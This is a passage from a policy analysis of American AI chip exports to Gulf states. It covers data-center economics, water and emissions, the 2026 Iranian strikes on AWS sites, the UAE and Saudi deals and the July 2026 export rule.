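The Gulf site saves $350 million a year compared with paying the ordinary American price for power, or about 5 percent of the site's total yearly cost. Heat could reduce the saving. Syed and colleagues compare an efficient new data center, which uses 1.2 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers, with an ordinary one in a hot climate, which uses 1.8. At the higher ratio, a Gulf site would need 50 percent more power for the same chips and would lose half of the price saving.

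If the owner can rent out the chips for an average of $2.50 an hour each, allowing for idle time, the site earns about $9.5 billion a year, or roughly $3 billion after paying for power, chips and buildings. Opening a month earlier is then worth about $250 million. A year of cheap Gulf electricity saves about as much as the owner would gain by opening six weeks sooner.

The price of power therefore matters little next to the opening date. A developer paying 12 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States for five years would do as well as one in the Gulf if its site opened 14 months earlier. If the Gulf could open a site a year or two before anyone else, that head start would be valuable to offer in exchange for chips. Lower rents or longer-lasting chips would change these numbers, but electricity would become the largest expense only if it cost far more than it does anywhere in the United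 States.

### Cooling water, desalination and emissions

Syed and colleagues estimated the environmental impact of a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in four places, including the UAE. They based its power use on Nvidia's specification of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, which gives 1.31 megawatts for the cluster. To estimate water use, they multiplied the cluster's yearly electricity use by published figures for cooling water, which are 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling.

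For the UAE this gives 20.6 to 34.3 million litres a year, and they report the higher figure because of the dry climate. They equate it with the daily water needs of 940 people, which implies about 100 litres each. But they also put water use in the UAE at more than 500 litres per person a day, so the cluster's water would supply fewer than 190 residents.

A 1-gigawatt site is several hundred times larger. On the same assumptions, and with efficient buildings, it would use 13 to 22 billion litres of water a year, as much as 72,000 to 120,000 residents. The full 5-gigawatt campus could use as much as up to 600,000 residents. But a developer can avoid most of this with immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Syed and colleagues estimate that it would cut the cluster's water use by 98.3 percent.

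They also describe a feedback loop. Desalination supplies 42 percent of the UAE's drinking water, so more cooling requires more desalination, which uses more energy and causes more emissions. The effect is small if the water comes from a modern reverse-osmosis plant, which pushes seawater through a membrane and uses roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres. Making 22 billion litres would take about 88 million kilowatt-hours, or 1 percent of what the site uses. Older plants that boil seawater need several times as much.

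Emissions are harder to avoid. The UAE's grid emits 467.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the small cluster would emit 9,624 tons a year, assuming inefficient buildings, and a 1-gigawatt site would emit about 4 million tons. Assigning Barakah's output to the campus would lower the campus's reported emissions but not the total, because the customers who use that power today would then need gas.

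How a chip export affects emissions depends on where the chips would otherwise go. A site in Texas running on its own gas turbines would emit about as much as one in Abu Dhabi. Syed and colleagues estimate that the cluster that emits 9,624 tons in the UAE would emit 412 in Sweden, where most power comes from hydropower and nuclear plants. These estimates are rough because they use national averages and a chip that Nvidia has since replaced, but they are good enough to establish that immersion cooling can solve most of the water problem and that gas is the larger environmental problem.

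### Whether a power shortage justifies sending chips

Supporters of Gulf data centers often present the trade as obvious because the United States is short of power and the Gulf is not. Their argument depends on four premises.

1. American companies cannot get enough electricity at home soon enough.
2. The Gulf can supply it sooner.
3. American chips in the Gulf serve American interests nearly as well as chips at home.
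4. No safer country can make the same offer.

If all four hold, a site in the Gulf is worth a supply of chips.

Soliman defends the first premise by comparing the United States with China. The US has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity and expects to add 400 to 600 by 2040, or roughly 27 to 40 a year. China added more than 210 gigawatts of solar alone in the first half of 2025. He concludes that the US cannot build fast enough for AI on its own soil alone, and that it should build both at home and in the Gulf.

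*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), written by two Carnegie fellows just before Trump's Gulf tour, rejects the first and fourth premises. They call worries about American power "overblown" because much of the problem is regulation that state and federal officials can change. If domestic projects still stall, they argue, companies can find plenty of energy in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, which are more reliable allies.

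The worked example supports them on cost. Tripling the price of electricity from 4 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $700 million a year to the cost of running a site that costs about $40 billion to build. A well-funded developer can afford that, but the power may not be available, because manufacturers of large gas turbines also have long waiting lists.

Supporters of Gulf sites have had a stronger reply since then, because the American public has turned against data centers. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, which researches elections. It found that voters favoured restricting data centers in 40 of 41 local contests in the November 2026 midterms, approving five outright bans and 12 partial ones. Electricity bills had become a campaign issue.

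These votes weaken the claim that regulators can solve the problem, since a president who speeds up federal permits cannot easily overrule a county's zoning. But places that put data centers on the ballot were probably already hostile to them, so 40 out of 41 is a poor measure of national opinion. Developers can also move to another county, though each move uses up time they are short of.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether chips or power is scarcer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that every large AI company was trying to buy every chip it could, so a chip sold to G42 is one that an American company doesn't get. If power is the tighter limit, that chip would otherwise have sat unused in a warehouse in Virginia, and the United States loses little by sending it to Abu Dhabi. The answer probably differs between companies and changes from year to year, so a licence for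 a few hundred thousand chips should depend on evidence that American buyers lack the power to run them.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also fear a race to the bottom, in which every developer has to use cheap Gulf energy and capital to keep up with the others. Energy is 5 percent of yearly cost, so cheap energy would put little pressure on a rival, but cheap capital or a much earlier opening date could put a lot of pressure on one.

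The second premise is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at scale. The third depends partly on diversion and partly on whether the sites survive attack.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel bombed Iran on February 28, 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, what Amazon at first called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the UAE and started a fire.

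Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power supplies. Customers who spread their work over several zones should survive the loss of one. The UAE region had three zones. According to AWS's public log (2026), firefighters cut power to the first site, including its generators, and the main storage service kept working normally because it could run without one zone. Less than a day later, a second zone lost power, and the storage service began to fail across the region.

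On March 2 AWS confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged equipment at a third, in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. AWS urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia.

AWS first expected recovery to take hours, then at least a day. On April 30 it expected to need several months and suspended billing for the region. In mid-November its log still listed the UAE region as disrupted.

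On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline, and the damage exceeded what Amazon's backup design could withstand. Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS has promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

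The damage also reached people who had not bought anything from Amazon. The American company MongoDB runs its customers' databases on Amazon's machines. In early September, it told customers on its status page for the outage, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that their databases in Bahrain were not working and that they could not move them or restore them from a backup.

Iran's strikes on the data centers appear to have been deliberate, since two direct hits on separate buildings of the same company within a day are hard to explain as accidents. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck the Bahrain site because it supplied intelligence to the American military, EnterpriseAM reports, although AWS described that strike as a near miss. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that the attack is believed to be the first time a military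 has targeted large American technology companies. When the article was published, only Amazon had reported damage, although Google, Microsoft and Oracle also operate data centers in the region.

These were general cloud sites. At a large AI cluster, most of the risk is to the hardware, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights on another continent and restart a training run from the last saved point. It cannot keep a spare $26 billion of chips, and American export rules and long order books would make them slow to replace.

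### Iran's later threats and the operators' response

Washington and Tehran agreed on a ceasefire in June, but it soon collapsed, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. An American naval blockade continued into late November, with occasional strikes. In October, Tehran escalated its warnings about the consequences of another war, according to Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026). *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, listed American data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables among the things at risk.

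In an interview CNN published on November 29, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-linked data centers in the region if Trump ordered new strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." He predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929.

About half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN doubted this. EuroZprávy.cz's *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán. Je hrozba reálná?*, a Czech summary of their views, reports that large and lasting attacks could badly hurt the Gulf's economies and its reputation as a safe place to invest, but would spare the American economy. The six undersea cable systems that pass through the Strait of Hormuz carry less than 1 percent of the world's international bandwidth. Gulf News' *Iran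 threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* reports that the IEA expects the United States to have about half of the global data-center market by 2030.

Rezaei's prediction looks wildly exaggerated, but his threat to individual sites is credible, because Iran has already hit some. *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point*, a polemical blog post by Johnson, describes an Iranian military video that named Stargate UAE and included a map of the site. The post also reports that in March Iranian media published a list of about 30 sites belonging to American technology companies.

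The attacks have also affected the campus in Abu Dhabi. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease there more than a year after the announcement. The war is a likely reason, but there may be others. Emirati officials have hinted at underground data centers, and drone defenses near the sites are another option. Johnson writes that Abu Dhabi is reportedly dividing the campus into smaller sites across the country.

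Burying a data center to protect it from attack makes construction slower and more expensive, which reduces the advantage the Gulf offers. Spreading chips across several sites limits what one missile can destroy. This works well for answering users' questions, because each request needs only a few machines, but less well for training a large model, where thousands of chips must exchange data constantly and long links between sites slow them down.

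EnterpriseAM cites security consultants who estimate advanced protection at up to 5 percent of construction costs. That is up to $700 million on the $14 billion of buildings and equipment in the worked example, or two years of savings on electricity. Fences and gatehouses, which don't stop drones, cost only $5 million to $20 million.

Backing up data abroad costs less than protecting it with concrete. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, says in EnterpriseAM that this is easier for Amazon than for a government. Amazon can shift work to its data centers on other continents, while a state that runs its own servers for banking or public services may have nowhere to send it.

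One solution is a "digital embassy", a data center on foreign soil that runs under the owner's law. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2019 that holds copies of its main government databases, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has one yet. Marks thinks the difficulty is persuading a host to accept data that it isn't allowed to see.

### Does the risk outweigh the advantage?

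Suppose an attack closes the 1-gigawatt site in the worked example for a year. The owner loses about $9 billion in rent, because the chips lose value while nobody can use them. If the attack also destroys a quarter of the chips, the loss rises to almost $16 billion. The table gives a rough estimate of how high the yearly chance of such an attack would have to be, over five years, before the Gulf site became worse for its owner than an American site paying 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

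| What the Gulf site offers | One-year closure | Closure and a quarter of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper power only | 4% a year | 2% a year |
| Cheaper power and a one-year head start | 10% a year | 6% a year |

EuroZprávy.cz reports about 115 data centers in the six Gulf monarchies, which would mean that Iran damaged about 3 percent of them in March 2026. Johnson uses a count of 233 for the region, which would lower the share to a little over 1 percent. The risk would be lower in a peaceful year, but in a war a famous American AI site would be at much greater risk than the average building.

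Cheap electricity alone is therefore probably not worth the risk of attack. A real head start of a year could be worth it, provided the region is not at war every few years. These calculations leave out the cost of protection and the chance that insurers will refuse to cover war damage, both of which weaken the case for building in the Gulf.

Soliman told EnterpriseAM that the war is no reason to stop, because Ukraine has built and expanded computing infrastructure under constant attack. The comparison only partly supports him, because Ukraine could not choose where to defend itself, while an American developer can build elsewhere from the start. Ukraine also protected its government data in 2022 partly by moving it to foreign clouds.

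The risk of attack affects the United States as well as the data centers' owners. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared Gulf data centers with Gulf oil, which the United States spent half a century trying to stop depending on. Their essay focused on the Gulf governments' whims and ties to China, but Rezaei's threat adds another reason for the comparison. An American president who considers striking Iran now has to think about how Iran might retaliate against Microsoft and OpenAI.

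Computing is easier to replace than oil. Amazon's customers moved most of their work to other continents within months, but an oil importer could not replace supplies blocked by a closed strait that way. The risk to the United States also depends on how much computing capacity it has in the region. With about 1 gigawatt operating in the whole Middle East, an attack would hurt particular companies and customers. Soliman expected the Gulf to install 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, and losing those in one war would be much more serious.

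Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed terms in 2025 that would limit this exposure. American companies could build some data centers with partners such as G42, but would keep their largest and most advanced operations out of the Gulf. The region would then have sites that serve nearby customers and whose work can move elsewhere after an attack. The UAE would also get much less than the 5-gigawatt campus it wants. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that whether exposure to attack should affect access to chips is now a valid subject for debate among cloud companies.

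## The UAE bargain: from the 2025 campus deal to the 2026 export rule

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. The deal behind it combined the UAE's break with Huawei, its money, and its power and land, which it had previously offered separately. In return, the United States would allow AI chip exports to the UAE. Fourteen months later, after the UAE had fought alongside the United States against Iran, BIS went further and let G42 buy chips without a licence.

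### The terms of the campus deal

The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes the UAE's matching investment. Two weeks later, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), outlined the security regime in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The chip numbers have weaker sourcing because they come from anonymous sources who described a draft to Reuters and Bloomberg. Malay Mail (2025) carried the Reuters report, and Fortune ran Bloomberg's as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

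| Term | Content | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi; G42 builds it, American companies operate the data centers | Official | UAE Embassy |
| Users | Large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers | Official | UAE Embassy |
| Matching investment | The UAE backs American data centers of at least the same size and power as its own | Official | White House |
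| Security | Emirati buyers accept audits, outside checks and supervision by both governments | Official, in outline | Al Otaiba |
| Number of chips | 500,000 of Nvidia's best per year, until 2027 or possibly 2030 | Reported draft | Malay Mail |
| Division of chips | One-fifth to G42, the rest to American companies | Reported draft | Malay Mail, Fortune |

SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described the draft's 500,000 chips a year as a guaranteed import quota, although Bloomberg's sources had warned that the terms could change. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that neither the White House nor the State Department had named the chips for the campus. The number fits the size of the site, since at 2.3 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips a year would fill 5 gigawatts in a little over four years.

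Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the unveiling that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Emirati banks and ministries would buy from those companies, or from G42 if it counts as an approved provider.

The matching investment is the UAE's main payment, and accounts of it differ. Under the White House's terms, the country is responsible and can invest in, build or finance American data centers. GuruFocus' *Microsoft and Oracle to Share 400K Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), summarising Reuters, reports that G42 itself would provide a similar American data center for each one in the UAE. Matching the full campus would cost about $200 billion, at the $40 billion per gigawatt used earlier, or a seventh of the $1.4 trillion pledge. The White House's terms would cost the UAE far less if a minority stake or a loan lets it count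 a whole American site.

The UAE may also be able to count money it would have spent anyway. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026) reports that the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers. OpenAI had already named MGX as a funder of Stargate in January 2025, four months before the campus deal.

Al Otaiba called the security regime the Regulated Technology Environment. Emirati organisations that buy controlled American technology must follow physical and cybersecurity procedures, submit to regular audits and third-party checks, and accept oversight by both governments. He said the American companies involved would also help protect the chips. How well this works depends on who chooses the auditors, whether they can see what customers run, and what happens when a site fails an audit, none of which Al Otaiba specified.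 Nine months later G42 announced plans to develop an "enhanced" framework for the same purpose, so the first regime was either unfinished or not strict enough.

### Licences, deliveries and the first 200 megawatts

Under the draft, imports would have started in 2025. BIS reportedly issued its first licences in October, almost five months after the unveiling, and only for American companies, covering several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. At the $60,000 per installed chip assumed in the energy example, $3 billion would buy 50,000 chips, an eighth of American companies' annual share under the draft.

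The best-reported reason for the wait is money. TechInformed, citing a Bloomberg story carried by Reuters, wrote that approval came after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, so the investment seems to have been a condition for the chips. The licensing procedure probably added time, since a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times describes such licences as laborious to obtain and often late. Some American officials also still feared that China would gain access to the chips. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports in *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* that this fear lasted long enough for Huawei to try to sell the UAE its own AI chips.

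G42 then received approval on November 19, 2025, for up to 35,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, about a third of the yearly share in the draft. ServerNews reports that in January 2026 G42's managers expected the first chips within months, with further deliveries from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. In February the contractor ALEC said that the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were up and that its crews were well into the mechanical and electrical work, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*.

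On May 9, 2026, Al Otaiba told an American technology conference that a first batch of chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would start "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Microsoft already had advanced chips in the UAE, so he presumably meant the first chips under the new deal. If they came under G42's licence for 35,000 chips, they could use at most about 40 percent of that capacity, because 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts.

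Since then officials have given different targets. An Emirati delegation to Washington in June promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Reuters again reported a target of 200. In late October, more than five months after the ambassador said "very soon", The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) repeated that figure and reported that the first phase's progress was unclear.

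Reports also confuse Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt project for OpenAI, with the whole campus. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives that figure as the cost of all 5 gigawatts, up by half from a forecast in spring 2025. Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1-gigawatt project. Reuters is much more likely to be right, since $30 billion would not quite pay for one complete gigawatt at current estimates.

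The other 4 gigawatts may not be built on a single site. Six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan because of Iran's attacks, and four of them expected a network of data centers spread across the country. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it keeps the project's details under review, which is compatible with what the sources described. Power for later phases is in development. The National reports that two state-backed utilities are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers. A $6.1 billion project due in 2027 will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night.

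### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS issued the rule on July 10, 2026, and it took effect the same day, without the public comment period that most American regulations go through. The rule moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. To keep the chip licence requirement in place despite the move, BIS named the UAE in the requirement and listed the exceptions.

The UAE is also unusual among A:5 members because it belongs to none of the four international export-control arrangements that have their own columns in Group A. These arrangements cover conventional arms, missiles, chemical and biological goods, and nuclear goods.

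The rule loosens controls on a broad range of goods other than chips. Before July, exporters needed permission for items meant for Emirati missiles or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. That restriction no longer applies. An American manufacturer can now show a controlled drone at an Emirati arms fair under a licence exception. Approved recipients can also buy military items, commercial satellites and spacecraft under Strategic Trade Authorization, the licence exception described earlier. The Federal Register rule treats Emirati buyers as follows.

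| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
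| State-owned corporations and other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. It omits both the 500,000 a year and G42's one-fifth share, so G42 can order as many as its suppliers will sell until April 2027. BIS called the approvals consistent with the May 2025 framework, so an unpublished ceiling may still exist. G42 also needs somewhere to put the chips, and the first 200 megawatts would hold only about 87,000. The licence was G42's tightest limit in late 2025, but construction had probably replaced it by the autumn of 2026.

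BIS also did not require audits or reporting as a condition for licence-free chips, and it did not mention the Regulated Technology Environment. It pointed instead to an American export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Listed companies still need a licence where BIS restricts a particular use or user, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the critics' commentary on the rule inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). In Core42's view, the new status makes AI more secure.

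BIS estimated that the rule would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, or 25 hours of paperwork worth $950. Industry analysts told the Journal that the greater chip access could be worth billions of dollars. Both estimates may be right, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Becoming "U.S. companies"

BIS stated the deadline for G42 and Core42 in two different ways. Under the rule's preamble, the two companies must reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, which implies that they would keep their approval automatically if they became American. Under the regulation, the approval lapses on that date unless BIS gives notice, whatever the companies' nationality. The regulation is binding and the preamble only helps to interpret it, so even an American G42 would be safer with a notice from BIS. If G42 applies for renewal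 instead, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide and BIS has five more to announce the decision. G42 would need to apply by about March 2 to be sure of an answer in time.

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what would make G42 an American company. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control specialists said they had never seen such a clause. The easiest option would be to register the company in an American state. That might not satisfy BIS, which describes the eight approved American companies as "U.S.-headquartered" and judges Chinese firms by their headquarters and ultimate parent. Selling a majority stake to American investors would be a much larger step. G42 could also put its most sensitive business into an American-controlled unit with its own board.

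The idea for the clause may have come from the Emirati side, though EnterpriseAM describes it as a threat to G42. The Journal's sources said in July that Emirati officials had been indicating for months that G42 planned to become a US company with mostly American owners. If so, BIS wrote an Emirati plan into the rule and set a date for it. The American government may still have had its own reasons for the date. It can end the arrangement if chips reach China and bargain over renewal. EnterpriseAM adds that the Trump administration likes to own parts of important companies, having taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel.

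G42 has made little visible progress since July. In September, Bloomberg reported talks about selling a majority stake in G42 to American companies. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which relayed the story, noted that no deal was final. In early November, G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had American shareholders and entities and kept reviewing its options. BIS did not reply to EnterpriseAM's questions.

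Becoming an American company would damage one of G42's main products. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and critical industries in the Middle East and Africa, and promises them the same legal control over their computing as if they owned the equipment. The US law on data that American companies store abroad would undercut that promise. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US control "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of G42's data centers for sovereign AI.

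Selling most of G42 to American investors would not necessarily end Emirati control. Sheikh Tahnoon could keep a special share carrying most of the votes, like the one Anthropic's founders hold. That would be a poor result for a government worried about chip diversion, because the same people would still decide who uses the chips.

### How the war entered the price

BIS opened the rule with its reasons, starting with military cooperation. It cited decades of joint work against Iran and allied groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, and the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. It then credited the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). After that, it cited trade, investment and the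 UAE's own export controls.

According to the Journal, Emirati officials first lobbied Washington against starting the war. After Iranian drones hit their country harder than any other in the Gulf, they turned aggressive and coordinated strikes with the United States and Israel. Trump called the Emirati president "a warrior" at a Group of Seven summit in France, and an American official said the decision to fight had shown the administration that the UAE was a reliable ally.

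Some of this help was hardly given in exchange for chips, since the UAE would have shot down missiles aimed at its own cities anyway. It had more choice about bombing Iran and helping to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, so those actions are closer to an exchange.

The UAE had also been getting much of what it wanted before the war. The campus deal dates from May 2025, and G42 received its first licence that November, three months before the first strikes. India had entered group A:5 in 2018 without fighting beside the United States, two years after becoming a Major Defense Partner. The UAE entered 22 months after its own designation. So the war probably sped up and widened a change that might have come anyway. The Journal's sources say that the Emiratis' old request was received more favourably once the war had begun.

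Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* points out that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status, not even Israel, which fought the same war. For chips, this comparison overstates the UAE's reward, because Israel's place in country group A:6 already exempted its companies from the chip licence requirement that BIS kept for most Emirati companies.

The rule's economic reasons are weaker than its military ones. BIS valued Emirati "foreign direct investment" in the United States at over $1 trillion, but Japan, the largest direct investor by the Commerce Department's own count, had about $800 billion at the end of 2024. Direct investment normally means owning a substantial share of a business, so BIS must have included ordinary holdings of shares and bonds, or promised investments.

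Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the UAE's help against Iran does not show that it can keep a data center secure. His point is sound. BIS partly anticipated it by citing Emirati controls on sensitive goods, but it published no inspection results or figures on diverted shipments. Only evidence about the servers, including who rents them, would settle whether the UAE can keep them secure.

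### The case for spreading American technology

Washington had a commercial and strategic argument for the campus before the war. Lutnick described the campus as a way to extend the "American tech stack", the chips, cloud services and AI models on which other companies build their products. Companies that write their software for Nvidia chips and American clouds find it expensive to switch later. Their payments help American firms develop the next generation of this technology, and Huawei loses customers whose orders would help it improve.

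The UAE Embassy also argued that American companies in Abu Dhabi could serve nearly half of the world's population with short delays. This is true but not very important for most AI products. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip from Mumbai to Abu Dhabi takes about 20 milliseconds. A round trip to Virginia takes about 130, and somewhat more on real cable routes. A chatbot often needs several seconds to write its answer, so few users would notice the difference, though live voice conversations benefit more. Extra capacity and compliance with local data laws are better reasons for an American company to build in the region.

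The argument that customers become locked in is stronger, though G42's history weakens it. G42 had built its systems on Huawei equipment but replaced them within a few years once the US government pressed it. A rich buyer can switch if it has a reason to, and a future Emirati government could switch back. In May 2026, Al Otaiba tried to rule this out by saying "We are not hedging" about American technology.

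The claim that the sales keep Huawei out was weak in 2025 because Huawei had too few chips to compete, but it would get stronger each year that Chinese production grew.

Washington's case also contains a tension, because G42 attracts other governments partly by promising that they will not be subject to American law. If G42 stays Emirati, it can spread American chips to customers who distrust the United States, but the US government will have less control over how those customers use them. If it becomes American, the government will have more control, but some of those customers may look elsewhere, perhaps to China.

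### The objection that the chips strengthen an authoritarian state

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies where political parties are illegal and voters cannot remove the rulers. Critics of the deal fear that AI will help such a government watch its residents, run its armed forces and influence its neighbours. Their fears have some basis in the government's record, which includes the alleged use of the ToTok messaging app for spying.

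The July rule strengthens their case. It allows the Emirati armed forces and all government agencies to receive AI chips without a licence and with no end date. Under Strategic Trade Authorization, those agencies can also receive items that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, partly to keep policing equipment away from governments that would use it against their own people. In 2024 Microsoft made G42 promise not to use Microsoft's technology for surveillance, but BIS put no such condition in the rule.

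One reply is that surveillance needs few chips. If each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents said on the phone or wrote 10,000 words a day, a generous estimate, software reading all of it would process 110 billion words. That is about 150 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If one modern chip running a medium-sized model reads 10,000 tokens a second, it gets through about 860 million a day, so about 170 chips could read everything. Turning speech into text would take more chips, but probably hundreds rather than tens of thousands. Microsoft already had enough chips in the country for this in 2024, and the government could run a downloaded model on a small cluster of its own. Refusing G42 35,000 chips would therefore have done little to protect Emirati residents from surveillance.

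The reply is less convincing as an answer to the fear of growing Emirati power abroad. Large clusters let a state train its own models, supply other governments and decide who in the region gets computing capacity. The campus deal gives the UAE some of that power even over American capacity, because the two governments agreed to regulate access to it together. If the UAE asked an American operator in Abu Dhabi to refuse service to an exiled opposition newspaper, the operator would have to either drop the customer or defy its host government. American ownership of most of the chips would limit this power, which was the aim of the draft's four-to-one split, but the July rule contains no such split.

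Supporters also argue that cooperation gives the United States influence over how the UAE behaves. So far Washington has used that influence for other purposes. The published and reported terms cover China, Iran, investment and the protection of technology, but not how Emirati agencies may use AI on people.

Al Otaiba responds to worries about trust by saying that the UAE already operates some of the most sophisticated American weapons and runs a civilian nuclear program with strict safeguards. The nuclear program is a good comparison. Before American companies could supply the Barakah reactors, the UAE and the United States signed a public agreement in 2009 in which the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. International inspectors check its nuclear material. The two governments have not published comparable restrictions on the UAE for AI chips or publicly named anyone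 who checks compliance.

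## The Saudi bargain, and Qatar's, compared with the UAE's

On November 19, 2025, the Saudi company Humain got the same chip approval as the UAE's G42, in return for a similar offer of money, energy and distance from China. G42 can now buy chips without a licence for each sale, at least until April 2027, while Humain still has to apply. In November 2026 Qatar became the third Gulf monarchy with an AI agreement of this kind, and the US government promised it far more chips than it had approved for G42 or Humain a year earlier.

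### The November 2025 agreement

Humain began in May 2025 with a large chip order but no licence to fill it. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, Nvidia planned to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Saudi sites totalling 500 megawatts. Approval came six months later, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

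The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit lists an AI memorandum that would give the kingdom access to American systems and protect American technology from "foreign influence". The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which was probably the same agreement under its formal name. The State Department's summary, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, data centers, AI applications and investment, but gives no amounts. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) reported that the partnership builds on the kingdom's land, energy and location. The Commerce Department gave the only number when it approved up to 35,000 GB300-equivalent chips for Humain the same day.

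The AI agreement was one part of a larger package. The White House also announced a Strategic Defense Agreement, future deliveries of F-35 fighters, the sale of nearly 300 tanks, and progress on nuclear power and critical minerals. Because the kingdom also wanted the jets and tanks, it is hard to tell how much of what it gave was for the chips. The UAE's campus deal ties each Emirati data center to an American one of at least the same size, but the published Saudi terms contain no such link.

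In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman called the 35,000 chips modest, since a gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000. He thought the approval mattered more as a legal precedent for larger sales. The UAE and Qatar later received larger permissions, but no larger Saudi approval has appeared. On December 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* still gave the Saudi figure as 35,000.

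### What Humain's contracts exchange

Humain's contracts differ mainly in who buys the chips, and so in who loses money if customers don't come.

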